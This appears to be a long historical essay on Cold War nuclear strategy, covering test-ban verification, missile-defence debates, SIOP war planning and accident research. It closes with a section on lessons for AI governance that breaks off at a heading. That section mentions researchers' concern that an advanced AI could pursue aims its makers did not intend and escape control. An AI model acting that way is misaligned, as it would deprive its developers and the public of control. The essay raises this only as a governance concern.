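| Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) | Britain, 1958 | That Britain give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did | Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston |
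| Women Strike for Peace | United States, 1961 | An end to testing and the arms race | A one-day strike by housewives, then pickets and lobbying, often about children's milk |

CND was furthest from the arms control theorists, because it wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons without getting anything in return. The Labour Party's conference voted for this in October 1960 and reversed itself a year later. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament activism has a "sharply asymmetric impact", since it is much more likely to influence a democracy than a dictatorship. This is a good objection to CND's demand, but it applies less to SANE, which wanted a treaty that would also bind the Soviet Union. Women Strike for Peace began two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, and had reason to complain about both the American and Soviet governments.

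The strategists provoked some of this hostility themselves. In March 1961, James Newman reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in *Scientific American* and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply, defending the need to think about the unthinkable. Its editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined, saying it was more useful to think about how to prevent nuclear war. Kahn believed he was doing that, and called his next book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. In 1968, Flanagan published an article by two government advisers that gave the campaigners much of their technical case against missile defence.

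### The test ban

President Eisenhower was open to arms talks but was not drawn to a test ban. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who has studied how protest affected American arms control policy from the 1950s to the 1980s, writes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that Eisenhower preferred his own ideas, such as "Atoms for Peace". According to Knopf, protest at home and abroad convinced the administration that it would have to put testing first.

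Once the governments started talking, the debate turned to whether anyone could detect a secret test, a question few campaigners could judge. Explosions in the air can be detected by their debris, but underground ones mainly by a tremor, which may look like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 170 to 180 monitoring posts could identify most explosions down to about 5 kilotons. They had little evidence except one small American underground test. More tests that October produced weaker signals than expected, which meant that an explosion of a given size could be confused with many more earthquakes.

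In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, described a way to make underground tests even harder to detect. He worked out that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would hardly shake the ground, because the pressure on the walls would be too low to crush the rock. He calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one kiloton. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, checked the theory, found it sound, and had to explain it to the Soviet scientists in Geneva.

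The cavity would have to be enormous. By a common rule of thumb for salt deposits about a kilometre down, its radius in metres is

$$r\approx 25\,Y^{1/3},$$

where $Y$ is the explosive yield in kilotons. Hiding a Hiroshima-sized bomb of 15 kilotons would take a hole more than 120 metres across, and the cheater would have to remove about a million cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing. Bethe doubted that a government would go to such trouble for what it might learn. Teller thought that the Soviet government might. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, written in 1962, used the two men as its example of scientific opinion resting on political judgment. That was fair to both of them. Physics could show that cheating was possible, but whether Soviet leaders would try it was the kind of question that RAND's base studies had also been unable to answer.

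The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many sites of suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. The Americans had once asked for 20 visits. By early 1963 they would accept seven, and Khrushchev was offering three, a number he believed American officials had told him would be enough. If there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test with three visits, 31 per cent with seven and 68 per cent with 20. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious cases. Even so, the difference between three and seven visits was small enough that it probably mattered more as a test of trust than as a safeguard.

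Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded SANE, helped the leaders overcome this obstacle by carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. After seeing Khrushchev in April 1963, he told Kennedy that the Soviet leader felt cheated over the inspections, and he urged a fresh start. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy announced new talks and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The negotiators met in Moscow in July and finished in under two weeks, largely because they left out underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspectors.

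The treaty still needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators' mail was running about fifteen to one against it. With Kennedy's encouragement, Cousins and others formed a citizens' committee, which placed advertisements and recruited business leaders, scientists and clergy. By September, polls showed about 80 per cent of the public in favour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the air, and better detection. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

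Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders, both countries had just finished long series of tests, and both wanted to make it harder for others to get the bomb. The protests explain much better why the two governments were talking about testing at all than why the talks succeeded in 1963.

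They also affected what kind of treaty the public would accept. Because the campaigns had focused on fallout in milk and children's bones, a treaty that removed the fallout but left the arms race alone looked like a victory. The Bulletin moved its clock back to twelve minutes to midnight, and the movement shrank. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer counts the strategists among the reasons Americans stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons, because their theories made the subject seem too technical for ordinary people and safely in expert hands.

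### Bombs in the suburbs

The argument over missile defence began among insiders, and for ten years the scientists mostly won it. On his science advisers' advice, Eisenhower refused to deploy the Army's first system, and Kennedy did the same. In 1967 McNamara brought the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. According to Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, all of them opposed an American missile defence except John Foster, the research director at the time. Johnson was not persuaded. That September Richard Nixon predicted that missile defence would hurt the Democrats in 1968 as the missile gap had hurt the Republicans, and four days later McNamara announced the Sentinel system.

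In his speech, McNamara named these scientists as opponents of a heavy defence against the Soviet Union. He did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the light defence against China that he was announcing. Bethe, Wiesner and Herbert York, the Pentagon's first research director, now took their case to Congress and the public.

Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, published the best-known statement of it in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Their article explained how an attacker could defeat Sentinel cheaply. The system's long-range interceptor, Spartan, was supposed to destroy warheads above the atmosphere. In space a light object travels just like a heavy one, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead, and if it is coated with metal it can look the same on radar. The air slows the balloons, but by then the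 warhead is seconds from its target, and only Sprint, a short-range interceptor that protects a small area, can reach it. The attacker can also explode a warhead high up, which fills the air with charged particles that block the radar.

A small Chinese force could exploit this. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* says the plan for Sentinel included 480 Spartans and 192 Sprints. If ten Chinese missiles each released one warhead and 50 balloons, the defenders would face 510 objects, more than all 480 Spartans could match one for one, and only some of the Spartans would be in range. One Spartan might destroy several balloons at once, so the attacker would have to spread them out. In April 1968 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon was discussing better interceptors, radars and early warning, apparently as a partial answer to the article.

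The article reached educated readers and some members of Congress, but a larger public took notice only when the Army began looking for land. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) reports that in November 1968 Army engineers were drilling test holes at five places around Chicago, one inside the village of Westchester. A physicist at the nearby Argonne laboratory tipped off the newspapers, and scientists in the area warned that a warhead might explode by accident. According to von Hippel and Primack (1972), most experts considered this danger minor, but the defence of cities became a public issue only then.

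Sidney Yates, a congressman from Illinois, put the residents' case at a House Committee on Appropriations briefing that January (*Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, 1969). The Army planned to put Spartan missiles in Libertyville, 25 miles from Chicago. Yates had got an Army expert to admit that missiles at a disused air base in Wisconsin, about 125 miles to the north, would protect the city just as well. The general in charge of Sentinel had told residents that an accidental nuclear explosion could not happen, but the Pentagon's leaflets said only that the chance was "essentially nil".

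Yates also asked about a bomber that had crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. He had read that the fall set off five of the six safety devices on one of its bombs. The printed record omits the Air Force's reply because it was secret. That October, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for many of the weapons' safety parts, concluded in a secret memo that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The experts who considered accidents a minor issue may have been right about the odds at a Spartan site, but the residents had more reason to worry than the Army admitted.

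Their question about location also led to the strategic question. Time's *The ABM* explained that the Army wanted sites close to cities so that it could later add Sprints, which have to be near whatever they defend. A thin shield against China could have stayed in the countryside, but sites near cities made sense as the first stage of the heavy defence that McNamara had said would speed up the arms race.

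In February 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, stopped work on the Sentinel site at Reading, outside Boston. The Harvard Crimson attributed the halt to protest from the community and Congress. A month later Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, the plan to defend missile silos. The change dealt with the residents' complaint about having missile sites nearby. Yates had said he would be much more inclined to support the programme if the sites were remote.

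When Senator William Fulbright asked Laird to name independent scientists who supported the plan, Laird sent a list of eight. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that a Senate subcommittee invited four of them, and three came. Two mainly wanted a heavy defence of the population, which Nixon had just rejected, and the third would accept only a very limited deployment while the Pentagon developed something better. Laird's deputy, David Packard, said he had talked to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and spoken for half an hour, and that he thought the decision unwise. Vice-President Agnew cast the deciding vote for the first two sites that August.

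The following year Foster told the senators that a panel including several opponents had found that the equipment would do the job. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, replied that the panel had reached no such conclusion. Goldberger called the plan "spherically senseless", because it made no sense "no matter how you look at it". The panel's report, which the Pentagon later released, showed that its members thought a cheaper defence of the silos was possible but that they could not agree about the defence against China.

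### What protest could change

Knopf draws a general pattern from the test ban, the ABM fight and the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. Protest can force a government to pursue arms control, or to make one proposal its top priority. Once serious negotiations begin, campaigners have little influence over the details. If they like a treaty, they can help a friendly president get it through the Senate. Knopf also found in a statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. Such a study cannot entirely rule out that the same events frightened both the public and the president, which is one reason Knopf also uses detailed cases.

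He describes several ways this influence works. Protest can make inaction politically damaging. Campaigners can form alliances in Congress, or strengthen officials who already want talks but are losing the argument inside government. They can also give officials persuasive information, or change people's sense of what is acceptable. In 2018 he tentatively added learning as another way. When protest forces a government to prepare for talks, its leaders have to read briefings about nuclear war and may become more cautious. But he points out that people can learn the same facts about the bomb and draw opposite conclusions, such as that it should be abolished or that their own side needs more bombs.

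The test ban fits this pattern well. The ABM case fits less well, because Johnson and McNamara had proposed limits on missile defence to the Soviet Union before residents of suburbs such as Libertyville began to oppose the Spartan missile. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* says that this suburban opposition forced Nixon to negotiate the 1972 treaty, but it probably only helped to make the Senate vote on Safeguard so close that Nixon preferred to trade the system away.

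### Were the insiders really a restraint?

Benjamin Wilson's 2025 book *Strange Stability* challenges the idea that scientists like Bethe and Garwin held back the arms race. It sets out in full his case that leading arms controllers' ties to weapons contractors and military laboratories shaped their advice. He told the Harvard Gazette that these arms controllers spent "a huge amount of energy" arguing that disarmament was impossible to verify and would be destabilising. Wilson observes that this was very convenient for organisations that depended on weapons research, and he thinks scientists could serve those organisations without realising it.

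Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* (2025) shows how this worked in public debate. The scientists criticised weapons on technical grounds, and a technical failing is also a reason to fund more research. In his 1969 testimony, for example, Bethe called Sentinel's components "well designed" and accepted that Sprints could protect missile silos, as Time reported. A senator could take this as a case against Sentinel or for building a better system.

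In January 2026 Wilson applied the argument to Bethe and Garwin. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), he charged that the two became public "opponents" of missile defence while continuing to work on it in private for the government. Several people wrote angry replies, among them Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both men, and Garwin's son Tom.

In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Barton Bernstein (2026), a historian of nuclear weapons, gives the most detailed answer on the documents. He points to a letter that Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969. In it Garwin attacked Safeguard and called on other scientists to speak out, but also wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard". Bernstein shows that Wilson reported a 1960 committee as saying there were valid arguments, when it said only that there "may be". He also notes that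 Wilson left out a 1965 panel's warning that deploying a missile defence might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage". He doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside contractor after about 1952. *Richard Garwin*, an interview recorded by Aaserud (1986), covers Garwin's consulting for two, AVCO and Convair, so the disagreement is about dates. The government has since closed Bethe's papers, on which Wilson relied, so other historians cannot check the documents there.

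The letter badly damages the charge of concealment, but Wilson's broader argument doesn't depend on that charge, and the test ban gives the argument some support. The Joint Chiefs accepted a treaty in return for more underground tests and an assured future for the laboratories, and the 1972 agreements also did not restrict research. But an adviser who sincerely wanted limits might have accepted the same terms, because a treaty that closed the laboratories would never have passed the Senate. Nor was the case against disarmament false just because it was convenient. Frederick Dunn warned in 1946, long before there was a missile industry to protect, that disarmament would reward cheating. Wilson is more persuasive about the questions that went unstudied. Scientists with security clearances could build good careers making weapons survivable, and had little reason to spend years working out how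 a disarmed world might detect cheating.

The insiders' defenders can point out that Eisenhower and Kennedy refused to deploy a missile defence even though no protesters had marched against one. Their scientific advisers knew what the radars could do and had access to the president. In 1967 the advisers still had both the knowledge and the access, but they lost the argument because Johnson was worried about an election and they could not bring him votes. Von Hippel and Primack found that most advisers kept quiet even when officials misled the public about their advice, partly for fear of losing their influence, and warned them against "confusing prestige with influence".

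The physicists needed the suburban protesters' votes to make senators listen. Primack and von Hippel write in *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, a later chapter of their book, that educated people had generally ignored the experts' debate for years, until the weapons came to their neighbourhoods. Moving the missiles to North Dakota would have met the residents' own objection, so they needed physicists to explain why the system would be a poor defence there too.

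*Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* attributes Nixon's decision to dismantle the presidential science advisory system to public dissent by some of its leading members. He abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, so later presidents lacked the group that had persuaded two of their predecessors not to buy a missile defence.

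## What later evidence showed about the strategists' influence and methods

In November 1960 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, went to Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha to hear how the United States would fight a nuclear war. After he reported back, Eisenhower told a naval aide that the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me". The war plan was among the government's most closely guarded secrets, and for years the people debating strategy in public knew almost nothing about it. Historians have since obtained enough of the record to compare what the strategists wrote with what the armed forces were preparing to do.

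### The war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62) combined the nuclear plans of the Air Force, Navy and Army, which had often aimed at the same targets. A joint staff in Omaha, mostly SAC officers under General Thomas Power, wrote it in the second half of 1960. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of Kennedy's briefing on the plan, is dated 13 September 1961, two days after officials finished playing Schelling's Berlin game at Camp David.

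The planners started with more than 80,000 possible targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. Many of these were close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. The planners then assigned weapons to each aim point until the chance of delivering at least one was high enough. The forces on alert could launch 1,685 weapons immediately, and with 14 hours or more to prepare, the total rose to 3,267. The plan's fourteen options differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare. The president could spare most targets in Eastern Europe. Otherwise, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy, the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

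Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a June 1961 report in which the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half the population, and 104 million in China. The Chiefs also estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces.

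The number of weapons depended heavily on how certain the planners wanted to be. If one weapon has a chance $p$ of destroying its target, the number needed to destroy it with probability $a$ is

$$n\geq\frac{\ln(1-a)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If each weapon's chance of success, $p$, is 60 per cent, two weapons are enough for a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but a 95 per cent chance takes four. Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 per cent for delivering a weapon to each target. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) shows from SAC's own histories that the planners achieved an average of 85 per cent. For targets that directly threatened the United States, they required a 95 per cent chance of destruction. Admiral Roy Johnson, the planning staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, recalled that SAC's officers never seemed satisfied to kill a target once, because overkill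 created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson's own service, the Navy, competed with SAC for money, but Army commanders also objected to the planned destruction.

Much of the strategists' advice was missing from this plan. Kaufmann had wanted to spare Soviet cities and hold a force in reserve, but the full attack would have hit 295 cities. Wohlstetter had spent a decade arguing that planners should judge a force by what would survive an attack. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that many of their bases would be attacked, but that the plan made no specific allowance for how many would survive. They had tried to reduce the risk by assigning weapons from different bases to the same target. The plan did include one RAND idea, a "fail-safe" system that let commanders launch their bombers and have them wait for an order to attack.

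The Joint Chiefs replied to Kaufmann that about 800 of the aim points were military and many of those were near cities, so Soviet leaders might not notice that the United States was sparing the cities. They added that fallout would still kill many millions, and that any weapons held back might not survive to be used later. These were reasonable objections. Six weeks later, the intelligence agencies were similarly sceptical that the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint.

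### Did the strategists change it?

Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* makes the best-known case that the strategists influenced policy. Kaplan traces a line from RAND briefings in the 1950s to the orders that McNamara's Pentagon sent to the military. The declassified record supports part of this. In May 1961 the Joint Chiefs forwarded to senior commanders a memorandum, drafted by Ellsberg, that asked for more options and a reserve force. The next nuclear war plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 with five main attack options, the first two of which avoided targets in cities. The military also took notice of civilians such as Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff. In September 1961 Kaysen questioned the ideas behind SIOP-62, the plan then in force, and sketched a surprise attack on only 88 aim points. An officer looked into his background, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's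 *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) notes that Kaysen was said to have "considerable status and influence".

SIOP-63 was still enormously destructive. The planners had to provide a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to nuclear bases, and significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. They aimed about 80 weapons at greater Moscow. SAC's historians doubted the reasoning behind the new options, since nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would show similar restraint. They also pointed out that a selective war required central control, which would probably break down because communications were so vulnerable. Burr finds that McNamara did not attempt another systematic revision, and that presidents did not get limited nuclear options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

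Contrary to Kaplan, the historian Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the theorists often supplied, at best, a rationale for policies that politicians had adopted for political reasons. The size of the missile force is a good test of this claim. If Ellsberg is right, McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles partly because he feared Congress would not accept fewer. His staff later worked out a rule for how large a force was enough. Alain Enthoven, who had moved from RAND to run systems analysis at the Pentagon, published the main calculation with Wayne Smith in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 30 per cent of its people and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Another 400 would raise those figures to only 39 and 77 per cent.

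This reasoning applied Brodie's idea of marginal utility to cities. It came too late to explain the original choice of 1,000 missiles, so Kuklick's account fits that decision well. But a rationale can still affect policy once officials have to defend it. This one gave McNamara a reason to refuse requests for more missiles, and the number stayed at 1,000.

Marc Trachtenberg's 1989 article on American strategic thought supports a more modest claim about the strategists' influence. In the passages that *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes, he describes people trying to find a political use for weapons that had made all-out war "an absurdity". Officials faced the same problem, whether or not they read the strategists' books. The strategists seem to have had the most influence on how the United States protected and controlled its forces, where the Air Force could accept their advice and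 still keep its bombers, and much less on targets and numbers.

### The missing fires

Kistiakowsky also objected that the planners of SIOP-62 had measured damage by blast alone and left out heat, the fires it would start, and fallout. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, made similar complaints. Burke added that the wrecked facilities at Hiroshima would not have counted as destroyed under the plan's criteria, even though they could not operate.

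Eden's 2004 book *Whole World on Fire* investigates how this happened. A large nuclear explosion can start fires over a wide area almost at once. As these fires merge, hot air rises and draws in wind from all sides, producing a mass fire or firestorm. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises Eden's example of a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Within tens of minutes, fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would wreck.

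RAND had considered this danger early. In 1952 Brodie, Charles Hitch and the physicist Ernst Plesset wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion. But the Air Force had a tradition of precision bombing, which aimed to destroy particular buildings, and its analysts became very good at predicting how much air pressure a structure could withstand. They designed tests to improve those predictions. In March 1953 testers in Nevada made a wooden house highly fire-resistant before exploding a bomb near it, so that they could see what the blast did. Because such tests added data only on blast, fire seemed even less predictable by comparison. In June 1961 the Omaha planners dismissed firestorms, saying they "may or may not occur."

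Eden's "very conservative" estimate is that counting fire would double the estimated damage from modern weapons. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast, which would mean four to 25 times the area. *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) concludes that leaving fire out let planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. It also meant that officials who thought they were limiting civilian deaths were working from figures that were too low.

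In a 2005 review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman accused Eden of inventing a conspiracy. He pointed out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s, and that blast had destroyed a larger area of Hiroshima than fire had. *Book review on fire*, a letter in Physics Today, replied that blast starts fires, and that the Americans who surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki had complained that fire damage made the blast damage hard to assess.

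Zimmerman is right that the calculations were missing, and urban fire is still hard to model. According to AIP's report on a 2025 National Academies study, fire models cover cities and industrial areas less well than countryside. But Eden explains the omission of fire by organisational routine, which requires no conspiracy, and that routine was partly why the calculations were missing. Uncertainty was also a poor reason to leave fire out, because doing so amounted to assuming it would do no damage. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a method for calculating fire damage, and it nearly entered the war plans. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, said that "fire is gravy" and cancelled the research in the early 1990s.

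It is harder to say how many warheads the omission of fire damage added. Fire does little to a missile in an underground silo, and the demand for near-certain destruction would have raised the numbers anyway. If politics set the size of the force, as it partly did in 1961, the blast figures may mainly have been used to justify a number already chosen.

### Bears and test tapes

The strategists' models also left out much of what happens inside a large organisation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched military records for accidents and false alarms, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with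 nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them from taking off.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone was running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan compared two theories. One holds that training and backup systems can make dangerous technology very safe. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that parts of a complex system will sometimes fail together in ways its designers did not foresee. Sagan had expected the military's good safety record to support the first theory, but he found that the second explained more of what happened. Backup systems could also cause trouble, as the alarm at Volk Field did.

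Linked failures can make simultaneous false alarms much more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of two warning systems gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems will give false alarms on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If instead one in ten of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, this will happen about once in 27 years.

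Schelling's model of mutual fear included false alarms, but he assumed that governments could choose roughly how often their warning systems would err. Sagan found organisations that did not know their own error rates and had reasons to play down embarrassing incidents. The payoff tables left out even more, because they treated each country as a single person deciding whether to attack. In the early 1960s, though, some American commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington.

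Later evidence supports Schelling's account of mutual fear. Burr describes interviews in which Soviet generals and defence officials said they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis, and had therefore wanted the option of striking first. SIOP-62 and SIOP-63 gave the United States the same option.

### Stability and America's other aims

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), the historian Francis Gavin argues that stability conflicted with other American goals, and that Schelling and his colleagues never resolved the conflict. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling tried to reduce the danger of war by accident or miscalculation. But in *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence*, he explained how to use that danger against an opponent, and he took the same approach in his advice on Berlin.

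The two approaches are not quite contradictory. Schelling's risky bargaining needs fairly secure forces on both sides, just as a person can rock a boat to frighten the other passenger only if it won't capsize at once. But a government that makes its forces safer to reassure Moscow also makes its threats less frightening. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin says most presidents have avoided this kind of bargaining. Nixon was the exception, and Gavin says Soviet records show Moscow did not understand the nuclear alert of 1973 as a signal.

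Gavin thinks Washington pursued both aims because it also wanted to stop its allies from getting the bomb. West Germany would do without nuclear weapons only if it believed the United States would defend it with American ones, if necessary by using them first. To make that promise believable, the United States wanted weapons that could destroy Soviet forces and limit the damage to American cities. Those weapons gave Soviet leaders more reason to fear an American first strike. This is probably Gavin's most important point, because if he is right, the contradiction came from American foreign policy as well as from muddled theory.

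He also disputes the history used to support the idea of stability. Strategists often cited Pearl Harbor as an attack out of the blue and the First World War as a war that nobody wanted. But by late 1941 Washington was making demands of Japan that both governments knew might well lead to war, and most historians now think that political decisions mattered more in 1914 than railway timetables. This criticism applies more to the popular account of Pearl Harbor than to Wohlstetter, who used the attack to show what a cornered government might risk. The rarity of accidental wars in the past also doesn't settle how likely they are with missiles that arrive in half an hour, because earlier governments had days or weeks to discover a mistake.

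Gavin also asks how hard stability was to achieve. If a few surviving bombs were enough to deter anyone, the Soviet Union was wasting money on missile defences and the United States could have let it. If the balance was delicate, the 1972 agreements should have made it safer. Instead, both sides then built more accurate missiles, and détente collapsed. Gavin does not blame the agreements for this. He points out that the superpowers had reached a better settlement in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Moscow stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin, and Washington agreed to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. The strategic balance had not produced that settlement, which might have been hard to find using a model that contained only weapons.

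### What RAND knew about its own methods

RAND's analysts knew that their methods could go badly wrong. In June 1957, Kahn and Mann's *Techniques of Systems Analysis* described a companion paper, "Ten Common Pitfalls", which had begun as a "diatribe" against common practices. They had softened it and removed all classified and personal examples. They named Wohlstetter and his colleague Andrew Marshall as co-authors in a creative sense. Another colleague, Harvey Lynn, wrote a parody called "Nine Helpful Hints", which Kahn and Mann liked enough to plan a chapter around it.

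Kahn and Mann explained why the successes of wartime operational research might not carry over to systems analysis. The wartime analyst knew the equipment, the objective and a good deal about the enemy, and almost any honest, competent person could produce something useful. The systems analyst was designing forces for conditions five to fifteen years away, sometimes without a definite objective, and they wrote that in this work "competent, honest people often don't do very well". At its worst, an analysis could be an elaborate rationalisation of a conclusion the analyst had already reached. They called the habit of becoming more interested in the model than in the world "modelism". RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) similarly advised that the question mattered more than the model.

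RAND taught much of this to Air Force officers in a one-week course meant to make them more critical readers of its studies. This was unusually candid for an organisation that sold advice. But the warnings mainly covered mistakes made by an individual analyst or team. A careful analyst could still use an intelligence agency's missile forecast or a targeting office's damage table without knowing what it left out. Removing the real examples also made it harder for outsiders to see which studies had gone wrong.

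### Why there was no nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Wohlstetter's admirers can credit his advice with making deterrence secure, while people who thought him alarmist can argue that deterrence was always robust because no leader would risk losing even a few cities. Sagan's evidence suggests a third explanation, that the world was lucky.

The absence of nuclear war does little to separate these explanations. If the chance of nuclear war is $r$ each year, the chance of avoiding one for 40 years is $(1-r)^{40}$. That is 96 per cent if the yearly risk is one in 1,000, and 67 per cent if it is one in 100. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should, after 40 years without nuclear war, favour the lower one by only about three to two. The record is stronger evidence against a yearly risk of one in 20, which would give a 13 per cent chance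 of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

Evidence about particular episodes is more useful. Officials were more cautious in the Berlin games than the designers had expected, which suggests that deterrence did not depend on fine calculations. China kept a small nuclear force for decades while facing two much stronger rivals, and neither attacked it, though they may have had other reasons to hold back. Both cases are evidence against the idea that the balance was always delicate. The false alarms of 1962 support that idea, since secure forces could not have prevented them. Secure forces did give leaders less reason to act on a doubtful warning, so RAND's advice may have helped. Deterrence may also have been fairly robust, and luck may have played a part, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

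The evidence is better on how well particular methods and institutions worked:

| Method or institution | What it did well | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's systems analysis | Found that bombers were vulnerable on the ground, and proposed affordable remedies | Depended on other people's figures for Soviet forces and on guesses about Soviet aims |
| Models of bargaining and surprise attack | Explained how mutual fear could start an unwanted war | Used invented payoffs, and left out organisations whose parts fail together |
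| National Intelligence Estimates | Recorded dissent, and changed quickly once satellites supplied photographs | Filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions about what Soviet planners would want |
| Escalation ladders and plans for limited strikes | Offered leaders choices between surrender and all-out war | Assumed that an opponent would recognise the same limits |
| Political-military games | Revealed players' caution, and forecast Hanoi's response to bombing | Used Americans to play the other side, and had little effect on decisions |
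| Harvard-MIT arms control seminars | Brought new ideas into government within months | Paid too little attention to the political causes of war |
| Joint target planning staff in Omaha | Coordinated the services' attacks, and predicted blast damage well | Left out fire, demanded too many weapons and gave presidents few real choices |
| Independent scientists and protest groups | Made testing and missile defence into public issues | Had little control over the terms of treaties, and lost public attention after 1963 |

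## A deterrence theory for AI, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers had spent about ten years searching nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that did so. They dealt with four problems: how people first try to control a dangerous new technology, how rival powers compete over it, which international institutions might manage it, and how a government can regulate it at home. Many of the lessons were warnings. Toby Ord, for example, noted that Soviet spies had got past even Los Alamos's security. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build something powerful, because rivals would be too close behind to give them time. Others took the failure of the Baruch Plan to mean that a country will reject any scheme that seems to lock in its rival's lead.

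AI and nuclear weapons differ in ways that matter for strategy. Hospitals, banks and armies all use AI, so governments can't easily restrict only the dangerous uses. Governments built the bomb, whereas companies build most advanced AI. A trained AI model is a computer file, and a thief who copies it needs only enough chips to run it, while a spy who stole the design of the bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. No single event has shown everyone what AI can do, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. Some researchers expect that a sufficiently advanced AI, unlike a bomb, could pursue aims its makers did not intend, in which case the country that won the race might lose control of what it had built.

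Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and shows which policies are unlikely to work, and the boldness of the Baruch Plan makes it easier to propose equally bold ideas now. Borrowing the vocabulary is risky, though, because strategists who spoke of "deterrence" and "stability" usually had in mind forces that could survive an attack and that satellites could count.

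### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

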